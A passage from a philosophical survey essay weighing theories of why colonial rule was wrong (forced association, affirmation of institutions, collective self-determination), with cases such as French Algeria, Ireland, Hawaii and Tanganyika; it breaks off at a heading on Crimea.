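If the principle requires individual consent, it says that nobody may control the members of a political community without their voluntary consent. But a policeman who orders an attacker to stop rightly controls him without his consent. Restricting the principle to lasting arrangements does not help. Valentini imagines a man who would consent only to laws that let him drive at any speed, take what he likes and injure whomever he wants. The police keep stopping him under laws that are fair to everyone, and his refusal to accept those laws gives him no grounds for complaint.

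The principle also fails to single out colonies. Most citizens of Spain have never consented to their government, so Spanish rule over Spain would have the same fault as Spanish rule over the Americas. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke, such as A. John Simmons, think that most state coercion without consent is wrongful, but Valentini argues that Ypi cannot defend her principle by appealing to their view. Lockeans would excuse some coercion if joining a state were the only way for people to fulfil their other moral duties, but they think it hardly ever is. Ypi, as a Kantian, thinks it usually is and still requires consent, so her position looks more extreme than theirs.

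Ypi's contrast between colonies and ordinary states suggests standards other than consent, such as an equal capacity to change the law. Valentini objects that no state meets this standard. For example, the president of the United States can change the law far more easily than a voter can. Ypi pointed out to her that any citizen may run for president, and Valentini answers that people differ in charisma and education. If we compare only ordinary citizens, a totalitarian state meets the standard, since its subjects all equally lack political power.

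These objections show that the standard needs careful wording, but they do not seriously weaken it. Most Algerians in 1900 had no influence on French law because that law excluded them, not because they lacked charisma. If the standard requires equal formal rights to take part and officials who answer to the voters, French Algeria fails it, while present-day Sweden meets it. Valentini has a better objection, that the Swedish takeover of Canada would also meet this standard because the Canadians keep an equal part in political decisions. A lack of equal rights inside the union therefore cannot explain why every takeover is wrong. Ypi could accept this, since she judges the making of an association separately from its rules, but she would still have to explain what was wrong with the making.

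Perhaps the Swedes wronged the Canadians by failing to track their will. This is a weaker standard than consent, because somebody can do what you want without asking you. Valentini doubts that it would satisfy Ypi, since a benevolent master may be very good at guessing what his slave wants. The standard is also too demanding for democracies, where majorities routinely outvote minorities. If Scotland had become independent, its laws would still have displeased many Scots.

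A looser version requires only that people endorse their membership and value making decisions together, even when they lose. Under that version, a group of Swedish anarchists who reject their membership in Sweden would be enough to make its government wrong in the way colonial rule is. Valentini also finds in Ypi a concern for how laws affect the descendants of wronged groups, but she sets it aside because Ypi's account is about procedure, not results.

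If what counts is instead the will of the people as a group agent, individual dissenters can no longer veto the association, but a tyrannical state can. The invaders in the welcomed takeover would then wrong that state by ignoring its refusal.

An obvious repair is to give a right of refusal only to groups that treat their own members equally and reciprocally. If that means tracking the will of every member, no group qualifies, and even Canada has no right to refuse a Swedish takeover. If reasonable justice is enough, Canada is protected but unjust societies are not, so some colonial rule would involve no procedural wrong. Ypi rejects this last result because she thinks people who had no representation in their old association should not be forced into a new one whose terms somebody else has also imposed. Valentini answers that this is again a complaint on behalf of individuals, so the case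 of the policeman and the anarchists applies here too.

### The colonised as a plurality

Han van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, calls this a false dilemma. He proposes that the coloniser stands in an unequal and non-reciprocal relation to the *plurality* of people under colonial rule, meaning those people taken together. Six neighbours can surround a house together without forming an organisation, even though none of them surrounds it alone. Likewise, France could deny equal terms to the Algerians together, even if there was no separate agent called Algeria for France to wrong.

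Van Wietmarschen argues that this view avoids Valentini's objections, though he accepts that it raises new questions about how to understand the distinctive wrong. It seems to deal with tyranny, because a dictator is only one of the people in his country, so his refusal does not count as theirs. It also makes sense of Ypi's remark about people without representation, which Valentini took for a change of subject. The subjects of a tyranny may have a collective complaint about a second ruler they did not choose, even though they do not form an agent and their state deserves no protection. The view also easily handles the attacker's objection to the police, because one man's refusal does not put a whole population on unequal terms with anyone.

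The anarchists are a harder case because they are also a plurality, as any set of dissenters is, and the other Swedes impose laws on them that they reject. A defender of this view therefore needs a reason why the Algerians count and the anarchists do not. One possible reason is that the anarchists can vote like all other Swedes and lose, whereas for most of the colonial period Algerians could not vote on equal terms with the French. This reason works for French Algeria and the benign colony but not for the justice-neutral takeover, because the Canadians can also vote like all other citizens of the enlarged Sweden. To condemn that takeover, a defender has to say that the Canadians were entitled to decide among themselves beforehand whether to join.

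So the plural reading avoids the objection about tyranny and part of the objection about individuals. It also fits poorly with a requirement of consent. Six neighbours who cannot make joint decisions cannot accept an offer, and if they adopt a way of doing so, they begin to look like a group agent. It is easier to say that somebody imposed something on them.

### Consent, or only no imposition?

Ypi calls consent an "imperfect proxy" for what an agent wills, since people can consent to a manipulative offer, and she says she is open to a better alternative. Renzo (2019) offers one in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*. He observes that neither the French nor the Algerians had a real chance to consent to the French government. But most Algerians rejected membership in the French political community, while most French people endorse theirs by supporting its institutions and cooperating through them.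 On this account, the wrong of forced association is ruling people against their will. Renzo thinks this is probably the best interpretation of Ypi, but he rejects the view because it would also cover Russia's annexation of Crimea.

The reformulation removes most of the objection about existing states. It now matters what *most* people reject, so the dissent of a few anarchists no longer makes Sweden's government colonial. If most members of a territorial minority reject the state that rules them, that state may still count as colonial. This would not trouble Ypi, who sees no significant difference between formerly colonised groups and oppressed domestic minorities.

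However, Ypi objects both to ruling people against their will and to ruling them without having asked. In the welcomed takeover, most of the subjects are glad of their new rulers, so on Renzo's version of the view nobody has forced them into anything. On Ypi's version, the takeover is still objectionable because they had no say in it, just as the woman whose parents pick her second husband has no say even if she is delighted with him.

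Renzo also sets aside the internal rules of the association, partly because Ypi concedes that these rules are not always at fault in colonies. This creates a problem for his view in the case of the contented colony, whose subjects endorse a foreign government that they cannot change or end. If the only wrong is rule against their will, they have no complaint. Ypi can say that they do, because they take no equal part in making the laws. She therefore has good reason to keep both parts of her account.

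Ypi's account requires less than consent but more than contentment. People must have an equal part in deciding whether to join an association and on what terms, and they must keep an equal part afterwards. A fair referendum would meet the first requirement. Those who lose it have not consented to the result, but they have had a say in it, so the anarchists cannot veto the association by refusing consent. A tyrant cannot exercise that say on his subjects' behalf. The policeman does no wrong if he enforces laws that the attacker had the same chance as anyone else to influence. The account still implies that many states were formed wrongly, which Ypi accepts.

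This requirement has its own difficulty, which is how to count the votes. In 2011 France had about ten times as many people as Libya. If the French and the Libyans had voted on annexation together, the French could have approved it even if every Libyan had voted against it. Every individual would have had an equal say, but it would be absurd to tell the Libyans that this answered their complaint. The two peoples would have to vote separately, and each would have to be able to reject annexation. But then the Libyans already have a right, as a people, to decide whether to join another.

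Weltman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He notes that imposition is the only wrong Ypi can find in *every* colony. When the United States took Hawaii, it could have immediately made the islands a state and their inhabitants citizens, and the internal rules might then have been fair. Likewise, the second marriage is objectionable because somebody forced you into it, whatever the husband is like. Weltman concludes that equality and reciprocity do not help explain the wrong, and that Ypi is relying on a right to political self-determination.

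Weltman seems correct that Ypi needs such a right, but it can be weaker than the one he rejects, which would let peoples close their borders and keep their wealth. On Ypi's account, peoples ought to negotiate over such things, may do wrong by refusing a fair offer, and must tolerate desperate outsiders who use land they can spare. Their only right is that outsiders not make the decision for them. Equality also matters more than Weltman allows, because it helps to explain why imposition is objectionable. The coloniser decides for both peoples, while the colonised do not decide even for themselves.

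But we cannot apply this standard until we know which groups are the parties. Ypi assumes that we know "what makes the collective a political collective", which is reasonable for Sweden and Canada but less so for many actual colonies. Britain joined the Hausa, the Igbo, the Yoruba and many smaller peoples in a single colony called Nigeria. If Britain had offered them a union on equal terms, they could have voted as one people or as many, and the result might have depended on how they voted.

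## The view that subjects could not see the institutions as their own

On whether Nigeria's inhabitants were one people or many, Stilz thinks that peoples do not exist before politics. A people forms when its members run political institutions together and come to value doing so, and some institutions never win that support. On what she calls her "associative" account, colonial rule was wrong because its subjects could not *affirm* the institutions their rulers imposed on them. To affirm institutions, in her sense, is to actually endorse the political cooperation behind them, under a government that protects basic rights.

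She reaches this account by ruling out two others, the instrumentalist view and the democratic view. She also sets aside nationalism, which would give each cultural nation a prima facie claim to its own state. A government that favours one culture, she argues, implies that its other citizens lack a full stake in its institutions.

### Why the vote is not enough

Stilz objects that instrumentalists see citizens only as "takers" of what institutions provide, and not also as "makers" of those institutions. The obvious way to satisfy people's interest in being makers is to give them the vote. On the democratic view, colonial rule was wrong because its subjects had no part in authorising the laws they lived under. The political theorist John Plamenatz wrote in 1960 that alien rule and democracy were "clearly incompatible".

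A democrat can condemn more colonies than an instrumentalist can. It is debatable whether an independent India in the 1890s would have protected human rights better than the British did. The democrat can condemn British rule without settling that question, because Indians had no national legislature to vote for, although they held some seats on local and provincial councils.

Stilz examines one popular defence of the democratic view, that denying people the vote marks them as inferior. Jeremy Waldron argues that each person has a view of justice that deserves consideration. Thomas Christiano adds that people whose opinions count for nothing may reasonably suspect that their interests count for little too.

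This explains what was wrong with the benign colony, but not with the enfranchised annexation. If France annexed Libya and made the Libyans equal citizens, it would brand nobody as inferior. The democrat could not object on behalf of the old Libyan state either, since it was not a democracy. A Libyan would share power with 72 million people instead of 6 million, but a single vote changes almost nothing in either country, and nobody thinks Germans lack a proper vote because Germany is large.

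In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz rules out the French invasion as the explanation by moving the case to Germany in 1945, which the Allies had occupied through a just use of force. She imagines that the United States turns its occupation zone into another American state after a joint referendum, which the Americans win because they outnumber the Germans. She thinks this annexation would also be illegitimate. As in the Libyan case, a democrat who wants the Germans to vote separately already relies on a claim they hold as a people.

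She also doubts that voting gives anyone much authorship. If a large group of friends votes on what each of them will eat, each has less control than if they had all ordered for themselves. Citizens of a large democracy are in much the same position, and some lose nearly every vote they care about.

Ireland and Algeria are historical cases in which people under foreign rule could elect members to a parliament they shared with their rulers. Stilz says the argument about equal status does not easily explain why either had a claim to leave, even though people at the time widely saw their independence as a just cause.

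Algeria is weak evidence for Stilz's view. France extended the vote while it was fighting the independence movement, after excluding most Algerians for more than a century, so a democrat can argue that the offer came too late to be trusted. Ireland is also an imperfect example, because Catholics could not sit in Parliament until 1829 and most adults could not vote until 1918. But the election of December 1918 comes close to the case Stilz needs. Under a much wider franchise, Irish voters gave 73 of their 105 seats to Sinn Féin, which refused to sit at Westminster. David Miller, in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, observes that Ireland's 105 seats were a small minority of 707, but that the same was true of any region of England. Unequal representation therefore does little to explain the Irish claim to independence.

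### What it means to affirm a state

Stilz draws on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel for a better account of the maker interest. Hegel held that freedom has an objective and a subjective side. People are objectively free when institutions protect their basic rights. They are subjectively free when they experience sustaining those institutions as an expression of themselves, and not as something an alien power makes them do. Stilz thinks reforms in Ireland and India perhaps gave people an objective basis for affirming British rule, but people there still could not affirm it.

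Stilz uses Christopher Kutz's theory of joint action to explain how millions of strangers can make a state together. Someone has a *participatory intention* when she does something because she sees it as her part in what a group is doing. A group forms when people know that they share such intentions, and the intentions fit together well enough for them to pursue a common goal. Citizens act jointly in this sense when they obey the law, pay taxes, vote and cooperate with judges and the police. A woman owns her house, for example, only because the people around her generally respect her right to it. Citizens need not support every policy of their state, and any political form with binding collective rules and central enforcement counts, whether or not it looks Western. Renzo also uses an idea of group agency to explain what colonised peoples lost.

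But people also obey the law out of fear of the police. A villager who paid a colonial hut tax helped sustain the colonial government, but paying did not make that government his own. Stilz therefore sets two conditions. *Minimal justice* requires the state to protect basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the ability to form and express political opinions. This is close to Buchanan's test of legitimacy. *Subjective legitimacy* requires that citizens by and large actually affirm their cooperation in a state that meets the first condition.

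Part of her case for the second condition is practical. A government without willing support has to force people to cooperate, which brings repression and unrest. Even subjects who would rather keep the colonial rulers benefit when the unrest ends. But an instrumentalist could accept this argument, and it gives no reason to object to a colony whose subjects are quiet.

Stilz also claims, more controversially, that affirmation is valuable in itself, because it lets citizens see their institutions as their common creation. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to his dealings with a life insurance company. He would not have minded if an equally just coloniser had replaced his state. A tourist in Brazil would not mind if Argentina annexed the country, since she only needs some system of law to comply with, but a Brazilian who values what she and her compatriots have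 built would mind. Stilz compares such citizens to herself as a professor. She skips college-wide faculty meetings and cannot name all the deans, but she would be upset if her university were merged with another, even on the same terms of employment.

This is the kind of individual interest that Valentini said a critic of the Swedish takeover would need. Canadians who keep all their rights would still lose an institution that they had made and valued. But whether they lose it depends on how they regard it, as Stilz accepts. She writes that if most people thought about politics as Einstein did, the objections to continued imperial rule would be much weaker, provided the rulers made it more just and democratic where necessary. She expects that most citizens would protest strongly against even a benevolent annexation. She is probably right, but the protests would not show what people cared about,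 since some might be defending a shared political project and others their language or their pride.

### The Hawaiian referendum

On this view, a conquest can become legitimate if the subjects' attitudes change. Stilz's example is Hawaii. In 1893 a group of American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy and imprisoned the queen, and five years later the United States annexed the islands. In the early 1900s a nationalist movement called for the monarchy's return, and Stilz thinks there was a case for it. Later the planters lost their political power and racial discrimination gradually lessened. According to Stilz, 93 per cent of the population voted for statehood in 1954, and by then any reason to restore independence had lapsed.

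The date is wrong and the figure is slightly low. President Eisenhower's proclamation admitting Hawaii, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, dates the vote to 27 June 1959. The website Statehood Hawaii gives the final count as 132,773 in favour and 7,971 against. That is 94.3 per cent of those who answered the question, not of the whole population.

The options on the ballot matter more. The U.S. Senate (1959) explained in its report on the statehood bill that voters would accept or reject immediate statehood, the new state's boundaries and the bill's other provisions. Nobody could vote for independence. Statehood Hawaii's *A statistical follow-up to the Statehood Plebiscite* describes the main question as a choice between becoming a state and remaining a territory. Someone who wanted the monarchy back could sensibly have voted yes, since a state at least elects its own governor.

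Native Hawaiians were also a minority in the islands by then, and they voted in the same count as settlers and the descendants of immigrant plantation workers. The result is good evidence that most residents preferred statehood to being a territory, but poor evidence that the conquered people had come to affirm American rule. This is a problem for Stilz's account well beyond Hawaii, because if a coloniser sends enough settlers, most inhabitants will eventually affirm its government. She can answer that Native Hawaiians may still have a claim to institutions of their own, as she thinks other indigenous peoples do, but that would mean the referendum did not settle the matter.

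### What alienation can justify

Other peoples remain alienated after their government has become just. Stilz compares them to the wife of a former alcoholic. Her husband is now sober, loving and sincerely sorry for the past, but she could still reasonably not identify with the marriage and want to end it. Stilz calls this a *warranted* failure of affirmation and finds it in Ireland after the reforms of the late nineteenth century, in Algeria in the 1950s and among indigenous peoples in the United States since the 1970s. Such a group has a strong claim to a new political unit if its alienation has lasted a long time, it has representative practices that its members can affirm more willingly, and it can build minimally just institutions on those practices. A national liberation movement can supply the practices.

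Scotland and Quebec, in her view, have no significant legacy of oppression. She calls their alienation a *simple* failure, and compares it to that of a man who has had a good life with his family but now persistently wants things they don't. He may still owe child support, but it is often better to let him go. Scots and Quebecers have a pro tanto claim because they keep finding themselves in the minority on basic questions about how to organise political life. This weaker kind of claim does not always justify heavy burdens on other people, so the larger state may make the departing group bear more of the burden of leaving, or offer federalism or devolution instead.

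Stilz develops the account in her book *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019). In an interview about the book, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession* (Morales-Gálvez 2021), she said that there is often a moral right to secede when nearly everyone in a territory wants to, war is not a real prospect and both resulting states would be viable. If a bare majority wants to leave and a substantial minority wants to stay, she usually prefers federalism, which gives each group part of what it wants. Before any negotiations on secession, she would require a clear proposal, a high turnout and either a supermajority or repeated majorities. A state may override a claim that would lead to civil war, but it may have to reconsider it once conditions are stable.

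These rules make Ireland a less certain case than it first appeared. In 1918 a large minority, concentrated in the north-east, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and war was a real danger. Those facts would usually favour home rule within the United Kingdom, which moderate Irish nationalists had sought for decades. Stilz can reply that victims of historical injustice are especially likely to have a right to secede, which fits the greater weight she gives to warranted alienation. But then the Irish claim to full independence, not just home rule, rests on past oppression as well as on alienation.

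Stilz recommends that indigenous peoples have the right to autonomy in internal and local affairs that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises, and she would extend it to other alienated minorities. She wants international penalties for states that persistently refuse it. She argues that if the United States forcibly merged the Navajo Nation into the wider polity, the Navajo would have no reason to treat the decision as binding, even if a national majority had approved it.

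Adom Getachew (2021), in *The State's Imperial Shadows*, asks how the account handles the claims Indigenous communities inherit across generations and the claims of colonial and neocolonial subjects outside a state's borders. Stilz (2021), in *Reply to My Critics*, answers that her book can support remedial claims to land and duties of repair between countries. She needs more than affirmation to support them, because the citizens of a former French colony may wholeheartedly affirm their own state while France still has great power over its economy.

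### Affirmation under pressure

Rulers can manufacture support through fear or indoctrination. Stilz replies that endorsement has no moral weight unless people are safe, have enough to live on and enjoy freedom of conscience, speech and association. She does not require democracy, since people who are free to dissent might agree, after open discussion, to defer to a monarch they consider wise. In her later chapter, Stilz adds that they must be able, perhaps through a procedure for amending the constitution, to withdraw this authority, which the subjects of the contented colony cannot do.

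Her safeguards protect against intimidation by secret police better than against the influence of schools. A colonial government could respect free speech and still teach two generations of children that its rule was natural. But most states teach children to accept their rule, so if such teaching were enough to invalidate affirmation, hardly any government would have its subjects' valid affirmation.

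Stilz's insistence on basic rights also has an awkward result. Suppose a colonial power now protects those rights but its subjects do not affirm its rule, and if it left, one part of the population would set up a regime that oppressed another. Stilz thinks justice takes priority here, because the new regime would destroy the conditions under which anyone could genuinely affirm it. Foreign rule may then be "provisionally legitimate" until the people can sustain just institutions. A group that could not do so even with aid would have no claim to self-determination.

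This is hard to reconcile with the UN's 1960 declaration, which said that inadequate preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. It also sounds much like the League's mandates. Stilz adds that a coloniser must not judge whether its own subjects are ready, and that ideally an impartial international institution would judge this and run the transition. She also says that a former ruler whose exploitation left a people unprepared may owe them material help. But the League's commission was international too, and the former colonial administrators on it were hardly impartial. It is unclear whether Stilz thinks the coloniser should stay or leave if no impartial institution exists.

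### Refusing to share a state

Anarchists are a problem for this view, as they were for Ypi's, because they do not affirm their state either. Stilz answers that affirmation must be widespread but need not be unanimous. She also thinks everyone has a natural duty to support some minimally just state, because without one people could not settle what belongs to whom or enforce their rights impartially. On her view, an anarchist who rejects every feasible state is refusing to do this duty, so his failure to affirm his state does not count against it.

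A socialist may only want a different state. But socialists live scattered among other people, and, as Stilz told Morales-Gálvez, a government cannot define property rights or set environmental policy house by house. This answer concedes that a socialist in a capitalist country may be just as alienated as an Irish republican was, and lack a claim only because his neighbours disagree with him.

People can also reject a state for bad reasons. Stilz argues that dissenters have no claim if they are alienated only because they hold gravely unjust political values. White supremacists who cannot bear to share a government with black citizens are presumably an example. But people in a rich region might want to leave because they find their poorer compatriots tiresome, and that motive is unattractive but perhaps not gravely unjust. In the interview with Morales-Gálvez, Stilz said that any persistently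 alienated permanent minority has a claim, "no matter what unites them", if a separate territorial unit is feasible without unreasonable burdens.

In *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021), Michael Blake thinks that Anna Stilz is inconsistent about people's reluctance to share political institutions. She thinks a group's reluctance to do politics with the rest of its state is enough to make the shared institutions presumptively illegitimate, but she gives citizens' reluctance to do politics with immigrants almost no weight and treats it as a sign of irrational or immoral preferences. In both cases people are objecting to compatriots they did not choose.

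Stilz replies that only the actual wills of "cooperators" matter, roughly, people willing to take part in just political institutions. Their wills matter because they have a claim against alien rule. Annexation imposes alien rule on them, but immigration rarely threatens to do so.

This reply distinguishes the Swedish annexation of Canada from the arrival of some Swedes in Toronto. It is less helpful with Scotland, because the English outvote the Scots in a common electorate, and enough immigrants could eventually outvote the citizens of a small country in the same way. Settlers have done this, which may be why Stilz says "rarely". Her test of who will actually govern seems right for telling settlers from ordinary immigrants, but she still has to explain why a Scot who loses elections to the English lives under alien rule if a citizen who loses them to naturalised immigrants does not.

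### Does affirmation depend on nationality?

Miller, who defends a nationalist theory, argues that Stilz cannot explain which groups are peoples without appealing to either nationality or individual choice. In her earlier work, Stilz followed Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side must submit to a common legal authority, and may force one another to do so. Miller points out that Kant never explains who should share a state with whom. If people need only a working legal order, a benign coloniser can supply it. Kant did condemn one state acquiring another, comparing a state to a tree with its own roots that nobody may graft on to another. But Miller thinks Kant assumed that nations have distinct characters, an assumption his liberal followers want to avoid.

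In earlier work, Stilz said that states create peoples by getting their citizens to cooperate over time. That account would protect Canadians from annexation by the United States, but it favours groups that already have states. Her later requirement of affirmation also covers groups without their own states, such as the colonised and the Scots. Miller argues that this commits her to voluntarism, the view that people may choose whose authority to accept. If alienated people must submit to some just government but not to the one they have, any territorially concentrated group can announce that it prefers its own, and political units may keep breaking up.

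Stilz's conditions reduce this risk, since alienation must persist and other considerations can defeat the claim, but they do not remove it. Determined separatists could probably build representative institutions in almost any region. The seriousness of the risk depends on how much harm new borders would do. Miller's complaint that Stilz has departed from Kant need not concern anyone who only wants to know what was wrong with colonial rule.

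Miller's argument about the causes of alienation is harder to answer. Stilz attributes Scottish separatism partly to distinctive political priorities. Miller cites studies that found Scottish political values very similar to those of large parts of England, especially the North, and he doubts that Norwegian and Swedish values differed much when the two countries separated in 1905. Northern English voters who share Scottish values have no comparable independence movement. Miller attributes the separatism to national identity, which includes language, history, symbols and sometimes religion. He says that a shared and explicitly anti-British identity is also what justified Irish self-government.

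Stilz can accept much of this as an explanation of why people feel alienated. National identity may be the reason Scots do, even if their claim rests on the alienation itself. The two theories still give different answers in some cases. Stilz counts Belgium, India and Canada as peoples because their citizens have cooperated to sustain a common state, although none of them is a single cultural nation. Many anticolonial movements likewise brought together groups that had little in common except their rulers, which fits her account better than Miller's.

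Yet those movements also show a limit of her appeal to common creation. Miller remarks that if self-determination were valuable only where it already existed, nobody would have a reason to begin it. People who had lived under foreign rule for generations had often had little chance to build national institutions together, so they did not yet have a state they could regard as their own work, and they wanted the power to make one.

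## The view that it took away a people's power to shape its own future

Some philosophers think colonial rule was wrong because it damaged a community's agency, its capacity to make decisions and act on them. A community can have this capacity without liking its institutions, and can lose it even if its new rulers do exactly what it would have chosen.

### A right that only a group can hold

In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman argue that a state has a moral right to run its own affairs if it is legitimate, meaning that it adequately protects its members' human rights and respects the rights of everyone else. As a first approximation, they identify human rights with those in Articles 3 to 20 and 25 to 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They leave out Article 21, the right to take part in government, because they deny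 that there is a human right to democracy.

This test resembles Buchanan's, but Buchanan gives no group a primary right to self-determination. Altman and Wellman give one to any group able and willing to run a legitimate state, whatever its culture or ancestry.

Altman and Wellman call the right irreducibly collective. The members can exercise it only jointly, and it does not come from their individual consent or votes. If a legitimate state chose an undemocratic government that still protected human rights, the choice would not necessarily wrong a member who preferred democracy. They think we need such a right to explain what is inherently wrong with colonial rule and with forcibly annexing a legitimate state. In the Swedish takeover, the Canadians lose this right.

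Altman and Wellman, like Valentini, believe that only the lives of individuals ultimately matter, so they say that an annexation wrongs a state's members, not the state. They compare the members to Jane and Jack, parents of two young children, whose neighbours know more about education and would choose a better school. Since Jane and Jack are not negligent, the neighbours may not overrule them. Nor should the neighbours weigh the better schooling against the parents' right, because interfering would wrong the parents, and that is enough to rule it out. By the same reasoning, if a colony's people could govern themselves adequately, a colonial government could not justify its rule by governing better than they would.

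In *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, Maguire (2022) distinguishes two reasons Altman and Wellman give for thinking that interference disrespects a group's members. The first is that people who sustain a legitimate state deserve respect for that collective achievement, much as a student owes Amartya Sen some deference for his work in economics. Colonised peoples often had no such state, so Altman and Wellman's second reason appeals to ability. Foreign rule disrespects people who can govern themselves, just as a law against women driving disrespects women who can drive safely.

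Eric Cavallero objects that being able to do something does not give one a right to do it. The staff of Yale-New Haven Hospital can safely remove his tonsils, but they have no right to do so. Maguire replies that a patient's right over his own body outweighs the staff's interest in using their skills, and that groups able to govern can legitimately expect to do so. A defender of empire would deny that such groups can legitimately expect this, so Maguire's reply assumes much of what is in dispute. But Cavallero's analogy is also flawed, because the colonised want to run their own affairs, which makes them more like the patient than the surgeons.

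Steven Weimer makes a different objection, which concerns minorities in democracies. Scots, for example, already use their political abilities as British citizens, so refusing them independence does not deny those abilities. Maguire agrees, and adds that the Scots' ability to run a state is partly an achievement of the whole United Kingdom, through shared institutions and transfers of money. Respect for achievement therefore does not give them a right to leave either. A colonial government could similarly take credit for a colony's ability to govern itself if it had trained the colony's officials. This is a good reason to base colonised people's claim on what they can do, regardless of who taught them.

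Weimer's objection also affects the enfranchised annexation. The Libyans had not achieved a legitimate state under Qaddafi, and after the annexation they would help to govern one, France. Altman and Wellman can answer that France denies the Libyans the ability to run a state *of their own*. They would then have to say the same about Scotland, which they willingly do because they think groups may secede even from legitimate states.

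In *Territorial Rights, Political Association, and Immigration*, Lægaard (2013) objects that Altman and Wellman fail to distinguish the state as an institution from the people as a political collective. He is writing about immigration, but the distinction matters for colonies too. If the right to self-determination belongs to the state, a people without one never had that right. Assigning the right to the people instead requires an account of what makes them a people when they have no state.

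### Deciding together

Renzo answers that people form a political community by knowingly cooperating through shared institutions. He does not choose between Stilz's account of this cooperation, based on shared intentions, and accounts based on procedures such as voting. He also thinks an inegalitarian community might act together by supporting a religious leader.

Members of such a community have an interest in deciding together, which is different from an interest in getting their way. Renzo imagines that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do what Renzo favours. His children get the upbringing he wanted, but the outsider has still wronged him, because he wanted the decision to be his family's. Similarly, if a colonial governor imposed a land law that a villager would have voted for, she could still object that he had taken the decision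 away from her and her neighbours. She would have no such complaint if her neighbours had outvoted her and rejected the law.

This is also how Renzo answers Valentini's question about whether colonial rule wrongs the community or its individual members. He says it wrongs both, because the wrong to the community consists in the wrong to the members who share this interest.

Renzo limits the claim in two ways. Outsiders must respect a group's decisions only if the group is reasonably just, and people belong to the group only if they are committed to deciding with the others. Some French citizens may lack that commitment, even if they have a duty to obey French law. If another country colonised France, they would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonial rule, although the colonisers could still murder or rob them.

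Maguire finds a similar gap in Altman and Wellman's theory. If respect is owed for a collective achievement, an American annexation of Canada would wrong only active, long-established citizens. Renzo's account can also cover recent immigrants, who can commit themselves to Canadian politics within a few months. Like Altman and Wellman's theory, it leaves out small children, though they will presumably acquire the interest later.

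### Hypnosis and coma

Renzo thinks a community governs itself only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to deliberate and act, which he calls the *agency* condition, and its actions must come from its own deliberation, which he calls the *authorship* condition. A person in a coma fails the agency condition. A person under hypnosis can still act intentionally, but fails the authorship condition because she carries out somebody else's decisions.

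In Renzo's view, a colonised community resembles the hypnotised person. It survives as a separate community with its own laws, taxes and officials, but outsiders make its decisions. They make all of them under direct rule and leave some to local rulers under indirect rule, as the British did in India's princely states. Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders in 1926, saying that he wanted to bring indigenous people into government. His hopes proved unrealistic, but Renzo thinks that the Tanganyikans would have had a complaint even if the scheme had worked, because laws that depended partly on the will of British administrators would not have been wholly their own.

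Renzo says that a community's decisions are its own only if all the inputs come from its members. Taken literally, this condition is so demanding that Denmark would not meet it, because it has to apply some European Union rules that it voted against. Renzo could answer that Denmark chose to join and may leave, which Tanganyika could not do.

A foreign government can control a country without colonising it, for example by bribing ministers or rigging elections. Renzo thinks colonial rulers also have legal *authority* over the country, so they owe the colony no apology or compensation when they overrule it, and the colony cannot sign treaties for itself. He says this combination of control and authority "subverts" a community's capacity for self-determination. For readers who deny that conquest can give anybody real authority, Renzo offers a version in which the rulers merely treat the colony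 as if it had no right to object.

Renzo does not count threats and economic pressure as colonial rule either, though gunboat diplomacy, embargoes and loans to desperate governments can also wrong a country. If someone threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe at work, the decision to open it is still yours, although you make it under duress, whereas it would not be yours if he hypnotised you.

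This account defines colonial rule more narrowly than Ypi does, since she also criticises former colonies' dependence on France. It also implies that a country whose president a foreign power has bribed for decades is not a colony, while an Indian princely state that the British usually left alone was one. But the two cases do differ legally, because a formally independent country can complain that foreign bribery violates its rights, whereas a colony had no recognised right to complain about being governed from abroad.

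Renzo compares an annexed community to a person in a coma. Its members no longer decide anything as a separate body, and any political decisions they take part in are the annexing state's. Indonesia committed atrocities against the people of East Timor, while Russia treats Crimeans as regular citizens, but Renzo counts both as annexations because no separate political will remains for the conqueror to control. On his account, the Swedish takeover of Canada destroys a community's agency, which is a serious wrong but not the distinctive wrong of colonial rule. The rulers of the benign colony do commit that distinctive wrong. So do the rulers of the contented colony, because their authority does not depend on their subjects' endorsement.

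Actual empires often mixed annexation with colonial rule. France made northern Algeria into French departments in 1848, yet Renzo, like almost everyone, treats Algeria as a colony. He can reply that most Algerians remained a separate, subordinate community because France excluded them from full citizenship. But on his account, Algeria would have looked increasingly like an annexed territory as France extended the vote in the 1950s, and it would be odd if that made French rule less colonial. Renzo expects borderline cases, and claims to describe the central features of colonial rule, not necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

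### Making Frenchmen

Algeria also raises the question of what a vote is worth if the rulers have shaped the voter. At the end of the nineteenth century, France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. Officials pressed chiefs to send their sons to France for training. Arthur Girault, who wrote a manual that French colonial administrators studied, described a policy of educating Africans, giving them the vote, dressing them in European clothes and replacing their customs with French law. He wrote that those who resisted were exterminated or pushed back.

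Renzo argues that this treatment did more than insult people. Members of a community draw on its values when they decide things together. If colonisers force other values on them, their votes express what the colonisers want them to be, so giving them votes strengthens colonial control. Coercion alone would not do this, because a person who votes under threat still knows what she herself wants. Renzo has in mind what the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon called brainwashing. At a detention centre at Berrouaghia during the Algerian War, prisoners had to shout for hours that they did not belong to the National Liberation Front, the main independence movement. Later they had to declare that Algeria's future was French. Prisoners who complied were given food or a pause in the torture.

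The argument is convincing about Berrouaghia but less so about schools in Senegal. Léopold Sédar Senghor studied in Paris, wrote his poetry in French and sat in the French parliament. He also helped found a literary movement that celebrated African culture, and became independent Senegal's first president. It would be strange to say that his political choices belonged to France. Renzo can still object that France required Africans to change their way of life to get a vote, but this is an objection to the requirement, and it holds even if those who met it went on thinking for themselves.

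### The argument from Crimea

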